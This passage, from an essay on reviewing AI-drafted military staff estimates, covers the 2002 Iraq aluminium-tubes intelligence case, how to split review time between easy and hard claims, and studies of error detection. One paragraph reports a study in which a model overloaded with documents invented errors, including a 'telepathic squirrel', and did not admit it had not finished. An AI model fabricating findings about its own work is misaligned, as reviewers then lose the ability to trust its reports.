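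Neither observation shows that anyone trusted the tools too much. Nguyen noticed that the plans were imperfect and treated them as a starting point, and more trust in a tool would be justified if 97 per cent of its plans really worked. But the published results don't show whether battle managers were more likely to accept a faulty plan after finding its aircraft, weapon and target correct, so the partial-checking trap could have been common in these trials or absent.

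The Air Force may already have some of the data needed to find out. Its *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), for DASH-2, included the same question about operators' confidence as the request for DASH-3. If the researchers recorded confidence for each plan, they could compare it with the judges' verdicts to see whether operators were less confident in the plans that failed. To connect misplaced confidence with partial checking, they would also need a record of which details each operator looked up before accepting a plan.

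## The aluminium tubes in the 2002 estimate on Iraq

Nobody can find out whether the plans in the Air Force's simulations would have worked against a real enemy. But we do know the truth about a hard claim that American intelligence analysts made in 2002 about aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and they called its pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence". The United States invaded five months later. Two official inquiries then reviewed the analysis. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence produced its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and the WMD Commission, a panel reporting to the president, produced its *Case Study*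 in 2005.

### The measurements and the purpose

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was seeking 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. The order specified a length of 900 mm, an outer diameter of 81 mm and walls 3.3 mm thick. These claims were easy to check, and they proved correct. Authorities abroad seized about 2,000 of the tubes that summer, so analysts could examine samples.

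The hard claim, that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, was wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had essentially stopped developing centrifuges in 1991 and that the best explanation for the tubes was a programme to make 81 mm rockets. Three senior Iraqi nuclear scientists also denied any plan to use the tubes in centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). One of them later revealed banned nuclear items that inspectors had never found, which makes his denial more credible.

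Some of the estimate's other easy-to-check claims were wrong too. The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of a special project, but Iraq had usually negotiated $15 or $16, and an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes. The estimate also said that many of the staff at a new magnet factory came from Iraq's old centrifuge programme, but those people had worked on a different method of enrichment. A reviewer who checked only the alloy and the dimensions would have found no errors and missed the ones about prices and staff.

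### Rotor or rocket casing

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed inside a tube called the rotor. The heavier atoms move outward, so operators can draw off gas richer in uranium-235, the lighter isotope that a bomb needs. The rotor has to be light, well balanced and wide enough to process a useful amount of gas. At this diameter it also has to survive years at about 90,000 revolutions a minute. A rocket casing has to be light and hold the pressure of burning propellant.

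High-strength aluminium can be used for both rockets and centrifuge rotors. Defense Department rocket engineers told the Senate committee that it was the usual material for cheap rockets around the world, and every agency agreed that the tubes could work as rotors after some modification. The dimensions distinguish the two uses better than the alloy does. This table compares the tubes with those Iraq declared to inspectors in 1996 for its Nasser 81 rocket, and with old centrifuge designs by Gernot Zippe and Jesse Beams.

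| | Tubes sought in 2001 | Rocket tubes declared in 1996 | Zippe rotor | Beams rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | about 900 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 | 2000-series aluminium | Duralumin |

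In July 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes matched Zippe's design. The inner diameter matches to within 0.2 mm, but the walls are more than three times as thick, which would triple the rotor's weight and rotational energy. The Beams rotor fits much more closely, but the Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, pointed out that nobody had ever enriched uranium with a cascade (a linked series) of Beams machines. Iraq had tried the design in the late 1980s and abandoned it. The rocket tubes match in every row of the table.

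The estimate included a table like this one, based on the CIA's work. The table gave Zippe's wall thickness as 2.8 mm, noted as an inference, but Zippe told the Energy Department that his walls were no thicker than 1 mm. The table also had no column for the rocket tubes. Someone checking it entry by entry could have caught the wrong thickness but not the missing column.

The CIA's better argument was that Iraq had asked for tighter tolerances than a rocket needs. A tolerance is the small deviation from the specified size that a buyer will accept. The Defense Department's engineers agreed that the tolerances were excessive, but said an inexperienced designer might well ask for them. The tolerances were also looser than a centrifuge maker would want, and machining the walls down to make a rotor would have wasted the precision Iraq was paying for.

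After the war, the Iraq Survey Group heard that engineers had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate. But just before the invasion, Iraq was accepting cruder, domestically made tubes for the same rockets while still wanting precise ones from abroad. The investigators attributed this inconsistency largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of superiors.

### Two sets of experts

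The CIA published its first assessment on 10 April 2001, saying that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department replied the next day that another use was more likely. In May it identified the rocket, and in August it set out its reasons in eight pages. The tubes were about half the diameter of the centrifuge that Iraq had tested in 1990. The WMD Commission reports that centrifuges made from them would have been so inefficient that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 to make enough uranium for one bomb a year.

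The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional ground weapons, judged that the tubes were highly unlikely to be rocket casings, partly because the walls were too thick. Yet its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's 81 mm rocket, though the Energy Department had published them a year earlier. Because the center was the recognised expert on rockets, its opinion made the CIA more confident that the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

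The CIA passed up a chance to find the mistake. One of its officers suggested getting the exact specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the idea in early September 2002 on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

The CIA tested whether the tubes could spin. The estimate reported a run at 60,000 revolutions a minute, and in January 2003 the CIA announced that a tube had run at 90,000 for two hours. In May, a corrected account listed 31 tests. Only one sample had run at 90,000 without apparent damage, for 65 minutes, and three that went faster had deformed. The Energy Department wanted a safety margin of about 20 per cent, which meant the tubes had to withstand 108,000. The CIA's centrifuge analyst explained why his agency had not involved the department: "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to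 prove." Even a perfect result would have shown only that Iraq could use the tubes as rotors, which nobody disputed.

### Vetting Colin Powell's speech

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council. He and his aides had spent several days at CIA headquarters reviewing the draft with intelligence officials. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence heard that his general rule was that any intelligence in the speech needed corroboration. A State Department officer understood this to exclude anything from a single source, but a CIA analyst and another official knew of no such rule.

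The State Department's intelligence bureau reviewed the draft on 31 January and listed 38 claims as weak or unsubstantiated. The drafters removed or changed 28 of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*, one of the claims they removed cited a photograph of an Iraqi with marks on his arm as evidence of biological experiments on people. The final version also dropped the false statements that the tubes cost $20 to $35 each and that the pressure of Powell's hand would deform them.

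By 3 February the bureau found the draft "vastly improved", but it still objected to the claim that the tubes' tolerances far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets. It said the tolerances were similar to those of one US rocket. Powell told the Council that analysts disagreed about the tubes, but he still used them as evidence.

A corroboration rule was unlikely to remove the tubes from the speech, because the dispute was about what they were for, not whether they existed. The rule did not work reliably on human sources either. Powell cited "sources" for a claim that a missile brigade was hiding biological warheads in palm groves, but the bureau had called the claim highly questionable, and the Senate committee received only one report to support it. His claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories had four sources. The main one, codenamed Curveball, was a fabricator,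 and the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that another was too. An official who had met Curveball sent a colleague a written warning the day before the speech, but it did not reach Powell.

Powell also said that Iraq was trying to make magnets of 20 to 30 grams, the same weight as those in its old centrifuges. Two of the old designs did use magnets of about 24 grams, but they were made of a stronger material. Those centrifuges also had rotors 146 mm across, so their magnets were irrelevant to a machine built from 81 mm tubes. A reviewer could confirm the weight, but it did not support the conclusion.

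### Whether this was the partial-checking trap

Confirmed details lent weight to the inference. In August 2001 DIA analysts found the CIA's presentation "very compelling", and their paper cited the alloy and the supposed match with Zippe's dimensions. The WMD Commission found that agreement that the tubes could be used in centrifuges led many analysts at both agencies to treat them as evidence that Iraq was working on centrifuges.

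Several of the confirmed details would have been just as true if the tubes were for rockets. For example, Iraq did use middlemen to hide its purchases. But sanctions barred it from importing the tubes for either purpose, and it used front companies even for everyday goods it could buy legally. As in the earlier calculation for the forecast of a northern attack, confirming these details did not reduce the doubt about the inference.

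In other ways the case fits the trap badly. Qualified experts had examined the judgment and rejected it 18 months before the estimate came out, so part of the failure was that people discounted dissent. George Tenet, who led the CIA, testified that he had not known of the debate until mid-September 2002. The estimate printed the Energy and State Departments' objections at length, but three senators on the committee complained that the public version dropped dissenting opinions. Officials also played the objections down as the views of "some analysts", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004).

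The WMD Commission's main explanation is that analysts assumed from the start that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, so they didn't need correct measurements to persuade them. They had badly underestimated the programme before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to be fooled again, so they took the evidence for rockets as a cover story. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysis, but the three senators argued that the administration's public certainty about Iraq had itself put pressure on the agencies. Neither inquiry measured how much confidence anyone gained from the confirmed details, so the trap may have played a large part or hardly any.

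The CIA concentrated on showing that the tubes suited a centrifuge, much as the auditors tested management's assumptions by looking for support. Comparing the tubes with Iraq's known rocket would have taken minutes, and an exact match in alloy and every dimension would have been strong evidence about their purpose. The commission stresses that this was largely a technical question and that the critical facts were "known or knowable". An easy check can therefore be strong evidence against a hard claim if the reviewer picks one whose result would differ under the rival explanation.

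Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes the Energy Department as the "only consistent bright spot". That is fair about the tubes but too generous overall, because the department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It based that judgment on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, and on reports of a uranium deal with Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. Its excellent work on the tubes did not make its judgment of the programme reliable. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on both the tubes and the programme, and it claimed only that the evidence was inadequate.

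### What Directive 203 requires

According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress to pass a law in 2004 requiring reviews of how well the agencies' analysis expresses uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put this requirement into practice in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, replaced that directive with *Analytic Standards* (2015) and has amended it since.

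The directive tells analysts to distinguish the underlying intelligence from their assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgments as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Applied to the tubes, the distinction might look like this:

- **Information:** Iraq is trying to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6 aluminium, 81 mm in diameter.
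- **Assumption:** Iraq is determined to rebuild its centrifuge programme and is hiding the work.
- **Judgment:** Iraq wants the tubes for rotors.

Analysts must state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what follows if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgment. One such sign was available in 2002. The Senate committee calculated that 32,000 rotors would need 64,000 end caps and 64,000 bearings, and it received no reports that Iraq was trying to buy either.

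Other standards in ODNI's directive cover the rest of the dispute. Analysts have to assess plausible alternatives, acknowledge significant contrary information, and give probabilities in fixed terms, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. They also have to make sure significant differences between agencies are "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers". The 2002 estimate had already brought the differences to customers' attention by printing the dissents.

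Labels also depend on the analyst who applies them. An analyst could have labelled the 2.8 mm figure for Zippe's walls "information" even though it was wrong. The WMD Commission also found that the hypothesis about Iraq's weapons had become a presumption, and analysts are least likely to notice and label assumptions of that kind.

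## Dividing an hour of review between easy and hard claims

Labels like those in Directive 203 show a reviewer which claims are judgments, but she still has to choose which claims to examine before the commander needs the estimate. Suppose the reviewer of the river-line estimate has an hour. She can check an easy claim in 1.5 minutes. A hard claim takes ten minutes, in which she can question the reasoning but seldom determine whether the claim is correct.

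We assume that 2 per cent of the easy claims and 30 per cent of the hard ones are wrong, and that when she checks a wrong claim, she has a 95 per cent chance of catching the error if the claim is easy and a 50 per cent chance if it is hard. Nobody has measured these figures for AI-drafted staff estimates, so it matters how much the answer changes when the figures change.

### Two plans for the hour

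Both plans use 55 minutes for checking and leave five for recording what she didn't check. In Plan A she checks all thirty easy claims and one hard claim. In Plan B she checks ten easy claims and four hard ones. Her probability of finding an error is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 for each easy claim she checks and 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 for each hard one.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy checks | 30 (45 minutes) | 10 (15 minutes) |
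| Hard checks | 1 (10 minutes) | 4 (40 minutes) |
| Easy errors found, on average | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Hard errors found, on average | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| All errors found | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Score if a hard error costs five times as much | 1.32 | 3.19 |

If every error counts equally, there is little reason to prefer Plan B, which finds only one more error in about every 14 estimates. On these assumptions, the draft has 3.6 wrong claims on average, and about 2.8 or 2.9 of them remain after the hour, depending on the plan.

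The plans differ much more in the kind of error they find. If a wrong judgment does five times as much damage as a wrong fact, Plan B is worth more than twice as much as Plan A. The factor of five is another assumption, and it won't fit every claim. For example, a wrong grid reference is a factual error, but it can put artillery fire on the brigade's own troops, which could do more damage than a wrong forecast that puts the brigade's reserve on the wrong road.

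The five minutes of writing cost little. Spent on more hard checking, they would find about 0.08 errors.

### When easy checks are the better use of time

Easy checks find 0.019 ÷ 1.5 = 0.0127 errors a minute. Hard checks find 0.03 errors a minute multiplied by the probability that the reviewer detects an error. Easy checks therefore find more errors per minute when that probability is below about 42 per cent, and it could well be lower for a reviewer who knows little about enemy tactics. If hard errors do five times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, so even a reviewer who is poor at assessing judgments should spend time on them.

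The result is just as sensitive to the error rate among easy claims, which was assumed to be 2 per cent. Above 2.4 per cent, easy checks find more errors per minute at the original detection probabilities. If an error in a hard claim counts five times as much as one in an easy claim, the rate would have to exceed 12 per cent before easy checks became the better use of time. Some AI reports may have error rates that high. In the tests of research agents described earlier, even the better systems gave no proper support for 22 per cent of their claims, although a badly supported claim isn't always false.

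She can learn something about this rate as she works. If only 2 per cent of easy claims were wrong, she would find two or more errors in her first ten checks less than 2 per cent of the time. Two early errors are therefore a good reason to drop Plan B and check the other twenty easy claims. Errors in easy claims are also simpler to fix. She can replace a wrong distance with the right one, but if she doubts a forecast, someone has to work out a better one.

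If she fully trusted the assumed figures and wanted only to find as many errors as possible, she would go further than Plan B and check five hard claims and three easy ones, finding 0.81 errors on average. She has two reasons to keep ten easy checks: she doesn't know the true figures, and she can learn something about the claims she leaves out by sampling each group.

### The textbook rule for unequal costs

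Survey statisticians have a rule for dividing a sample between groups when some items cost more to check. It gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate for a fixed budget. The number of checks in each stratum should be proportional to

N·S/√c

where N is the number of claims in the stratum, S is the standard deviation within it, and c is the cost of one check. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives the formula and cites the standard textbooks. For claims that are either right or wrong, S is approximately √(p(1 − p)), where p is the error rate. It is small when nearly all the claims are right, because a few checks are then enough to show what the group is like.

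For the easy claims, S is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, and the formula gives 30 × 0.14 ÷ √1.5 = 3.43. For the hard claims, S is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.458, and the formula gives 10 × 0.458 ÷ √10 = 1.45. She should therefore make 2.37 easy checks for every hard one. In 55 minutes, she can make 9.6 easy checks and 4.1 hard ones, or about ten and four.

*Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* (Kadane, 2005) gives a way to avoid the fractions. Kadane was planning an audit of a government database and could guess which records would take longer to check, but his estimate of the total time could have been wrong by a factor of two or even five. His method starts with one item from each stratum, then always takes the next item from the stratum where it reduces the variance most per unit of checking time. Wright (2019), at the US Census Bureau, gave an elementary derivation of the method.

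Applying Kadane's method to the estimate produces exactly ten easy and four hard checks at 55 minutes. It also gives her an order to work in. If the commander calls for the estimate after half an hour, she will have made six easy checks and two hard ones, the best division for the time she had. The order stays the same even if every check takes twice as long as she expected.

Kadane adds the condition that the decision to stop must not depend on what the checks find. A reviewer who changes her plan after finding two early errors breaks this condition. She is probably right to change the plan, but she can't then analyse her results as if she had followed the original one.

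The rule and Plan B agree partly by coincidence. The rule is designed to measure the error rate when checks catch every error in the claims checked, while the two plans are designed to find errors. If a hard error counts five times as much as an easy one in the total she wants to estimate, the same formula gives about two easy checks and five hard ones.

Even with the best division of the hour, her sample is too small to be informative. With perfect detection, her estimate of the error rate among the hard claims would still have a standard error of about 19 percentage points. If she had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each error, she would find nothing in four hard checks 6 per cent of the time (0.5^4) even if all ten hard claims were wrong. Finding no errors in four hard checks therefore wouldn't let her rule out, at the 95 per cent level, that all ten are wrong.

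### Forming an estimate before reading the draft's

A reviewer could raise the probability of detecting an error in a hard claim by answering the question herself before she sees the draft's answer. A colleague could give her the enemy positions, the map and the weather forecast but withhold the prediction. She would write down where she expects the main attack and how likely she thinks it is, then compare her answer with the draft's.

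Auditors do something similar when they develop their own figure for something a company has estimated. PCAOB staff warn that auditors may otherwise anchor on management's number and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. An auditor can use the company's method with her own assumptions if she has a reasonable basis for them.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters if people record their own judgment before seeing an AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions together with the image, and eight had to record their own first. When the AI reported a finding, those who judged first agreed with it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the others. On the findings about which experts disagree least, those who judged first were right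 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94 and 96 per cent.

These differences in accuracy are small enough to be chance. But both groups took about 190 seconds an image, so judging first may give a reviewer some independence for little extra time. It may also make her attached to her own answer. The radiologists who judged first changed their minds in only 5 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

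*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 70 doctors, found no advantage in working through a case before seeing the AI's analysis. Doctors who did so scored 82 per cent and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who saw it first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored higher than doctors did without it, so deferring to it usually helped. But a reviewer's job is to catch the cases where deferring doesn't help, and an average score gives little information about those.

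The trial also found that the AI was more likely to repeat the doctors' diagnoses when the doctors entered their answers first. All three of their diagnoses then appeared on the AI's list in 48 per cent of the cases examined, against 3 per cent when the AI went first. A reviewer who wants a second opinion from a model should leave her own estimate out of the prompt.

If a reviewer has little confidence in her own estimate, it may not stop her from adopting the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, the least confident people switched to the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time and the most confident 36 per cent. More confident people were still less likely to switch when the analysis accounted for who was right. A personnel officer who guesses "north" with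 no feel for the terrain will probably abandon the guess on reading "south" in the draft.

If she and the draft agree, she also has to ask whether they relied on the same report, which could have misled both.

### Finding the assumption that would overturn it

Suppose the forecast is that the enemy will culminate within 36 hours, because he has fuel for 24 hours and will receive one convoy with enough for 12 more. A second convoy would take him to 48 hours, and perhaps to the river. The forecast therefore depends on whether a second convoy can get through, and the reviewer can look for reports of fuel trucks, depots and open roads. She may not find an answer, but she has turned part of a hard claim into easy ones and can tell the commander what to watch for.

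For a company's most uncertain estimates, the PCAOB expects auditors to understand how management analysed the effect of other reasonably likely assumptions. Its staff list failure to do so among the common deficiencies at firms that audit smaller companies. This guidance comes from inspections, and there seems to be no experiment showing that people who name the critical assumption catch more bad judgments. Naming it would have helped in the case of the aluminium tubes, because the CIA's judgment assumed that the tubes did not match Iraq's rockets.

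### Asking whether the claim is wrong

The wording of the question may also matter. In one experiment, audit managers planned more hours when a procedure asked whether forecasts had *not* been accurate, but the experiment didn't measure whether the extra hours would catch more errors.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors AI reviewers detected, though they varied how detailed the instructions were, not whether they were positive or negative. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then gave each model either one sentence asking for a referee's report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. On the astrophysics papers, the long instructions helped the weaker reviewers most. They raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 12 to 37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7's from 37 to 53 per cent,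 while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 61 per cent.

A reviewer who looks for faults will also flag some sound claims. If she wrongly rejects a tenth of the sound judgments she examines, then in Plan B's four hard checks she will raise 0.28 false alarms on average and catch 0.60 real errors. The scores for the two plans don't count false alarms. She can limit the damage by reporting a doubt with its reason instead of deleting the claim.

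### Planting errors to measure detection

The choice between the plans depends heavily on the reviewer's detection probability, which a staff can measure. A colleague copies an old estimate, puts errors in some of its claims, and gives it to the reviewer without saying which claims were changed. The share of planted errors she catches approximates her detection probability. The colleague should plant both easy and hard errors and count them separately, since a single average would hide the difference between her detection rates for the two.

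Planting an easy error, such as a wrong distance, is simple. Planting a hard one takes more thought, because nobody can know whether a forecast of a future battle is false. But a colleague can change the analysis so that the evidence no longer supports the conclusion. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples from research papers, such as changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to a claim that the new method consistently beats them all, or reversing a trend that a table elsewhere still reports correctly. A staff could also use an exercise whose outcome it knows.

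Human reviewers have done poorly on such tests. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major errors in its methods. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 errors per paper, or 29 to 33 per cent, and short training made little difference. If a reviewer caught 30 per cent of the errors in the hard claims they checked, they would find an average of 0.66 errors under Plan A and 0.55 under Plan B. If errors in hard claims count five times as much as errors in easy ones, Plan B would still score almost twice as high, 1.99 against 1.02.

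For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven AI reviewers caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure. A staff that uses several models would still need a person to check for what the draft leaves out.

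The best system cost about 30 cents a paper, so the main limit is the time people have to read its comments. It made 512 comments on the ten papers. At a minute each, the comments on one paper would take nearly the whole hour. Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested another AI checker for both missed mistakes and false alarms. The checker found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes. Researchers also examined the 316 problems it reported in 60 published papers and found that 83 per cent were real.

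The same system can also be much better at finding some types of error than others. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 80 per cent of the wrong numbers that Zubeldia and colleagues had planted but only 18 per cent of the misrepresented citations. Errors in conclusions may be even harder to find. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion, and the best reviewer found 27 per cent of the errors. That reviewer ran on a small model, so stronger models might do better. None of these tests covers forecasts, and Zubeldia and colleagues chose to plant only errors that they could define objectively and locate in the text.

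A model can fail badly when it has too much to check. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) found that a model recovered half of the planted errors in single documents but only 2.8 per cent in large batches. It invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents, instead of reporting that it had not finished. The researchers recommend checking small batches and mechanically comparing every reported error with the source text.

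Litvak's first set of planted errors was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them, and a staff that plants such errors will overestimate its reviewers. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches five of ten planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true detection probability is 19 to 81 per cent, which is enough to show that she is above the 8 per cent threshold. But even if she caught 50 of 100, the interval would be 40 to 60 per cent, too wide to show that she is above 42 per cent.

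### Why a proof is easier to trust

In a formal proof, a computer does the checking that is difficult in reviews of AI analysis. A mathematician or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. A proof of ten thousand steps takes people no more effort to verify than a proof of ten. They only have to check that the formal statement, including its definitions, is the theorem they wanted, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

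Checking selected equations by computer doesn't give the same assurance as a proof checker, which checks every step. Zubeldia and colleagues built a review system, Skepthical, in which a language model picks out mathematical claims and a computer algebra program tests them. It found 74 per cent of the planted mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, no more than GPT-5.5 found with the one-sentence request.

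A computer could verify all the arithmetic in the fuel forecast, but it can't derive from axioms whether a second convoy will arrive. Someone has to supply that premise, and most of the doubt is about whether it's true.

### A sample review note

Suppose the reviewer follows Plan B. She draws ten easy claims at random so they can represent all thirty. She picks the four hard claims because the commander's decision depends on them, which means they can't represent the other six. She finds no errors in the ten easy claims, so the earlier method gives a limit of six wrong claims among the thirty. She uses her last five minutes to write this note.

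| Status | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | The main attack will come along the northern road | The reviewer's own estimate, made before reading the draft's, is north, 60 per cent. Both rely on a single report of the tank battalion's position. |
| Checked | The enemy will culminate within 36 hours | Wrong if a second fuel convoy gets through. No report rules that out. |
| Checked | Rain will cut his rate of advance by more than half | Unsupported. The cited table covers terrain and has no entry for rain. Ask the engineers about the soil. |
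| Checked | The recommended plan carries the least risk | Holds only if the main attack comes in the north. |
| Sampled | 30 distances, fuel rates, unit names and similar details | Ten random checks against sources and calculations found no errors. At the 95 per cent level, at most six of the 30 are wrong. |
| Accepted on trust | Six other judgments, including when the enemy will commit his reserve | Nobody has examined them. The clean sample above does not cover them. |
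| Accepted on trust | The accuracy of the intelligence reports, and the absence of important omissions | The reviewer consulted no second source and did not search for missing facts. |
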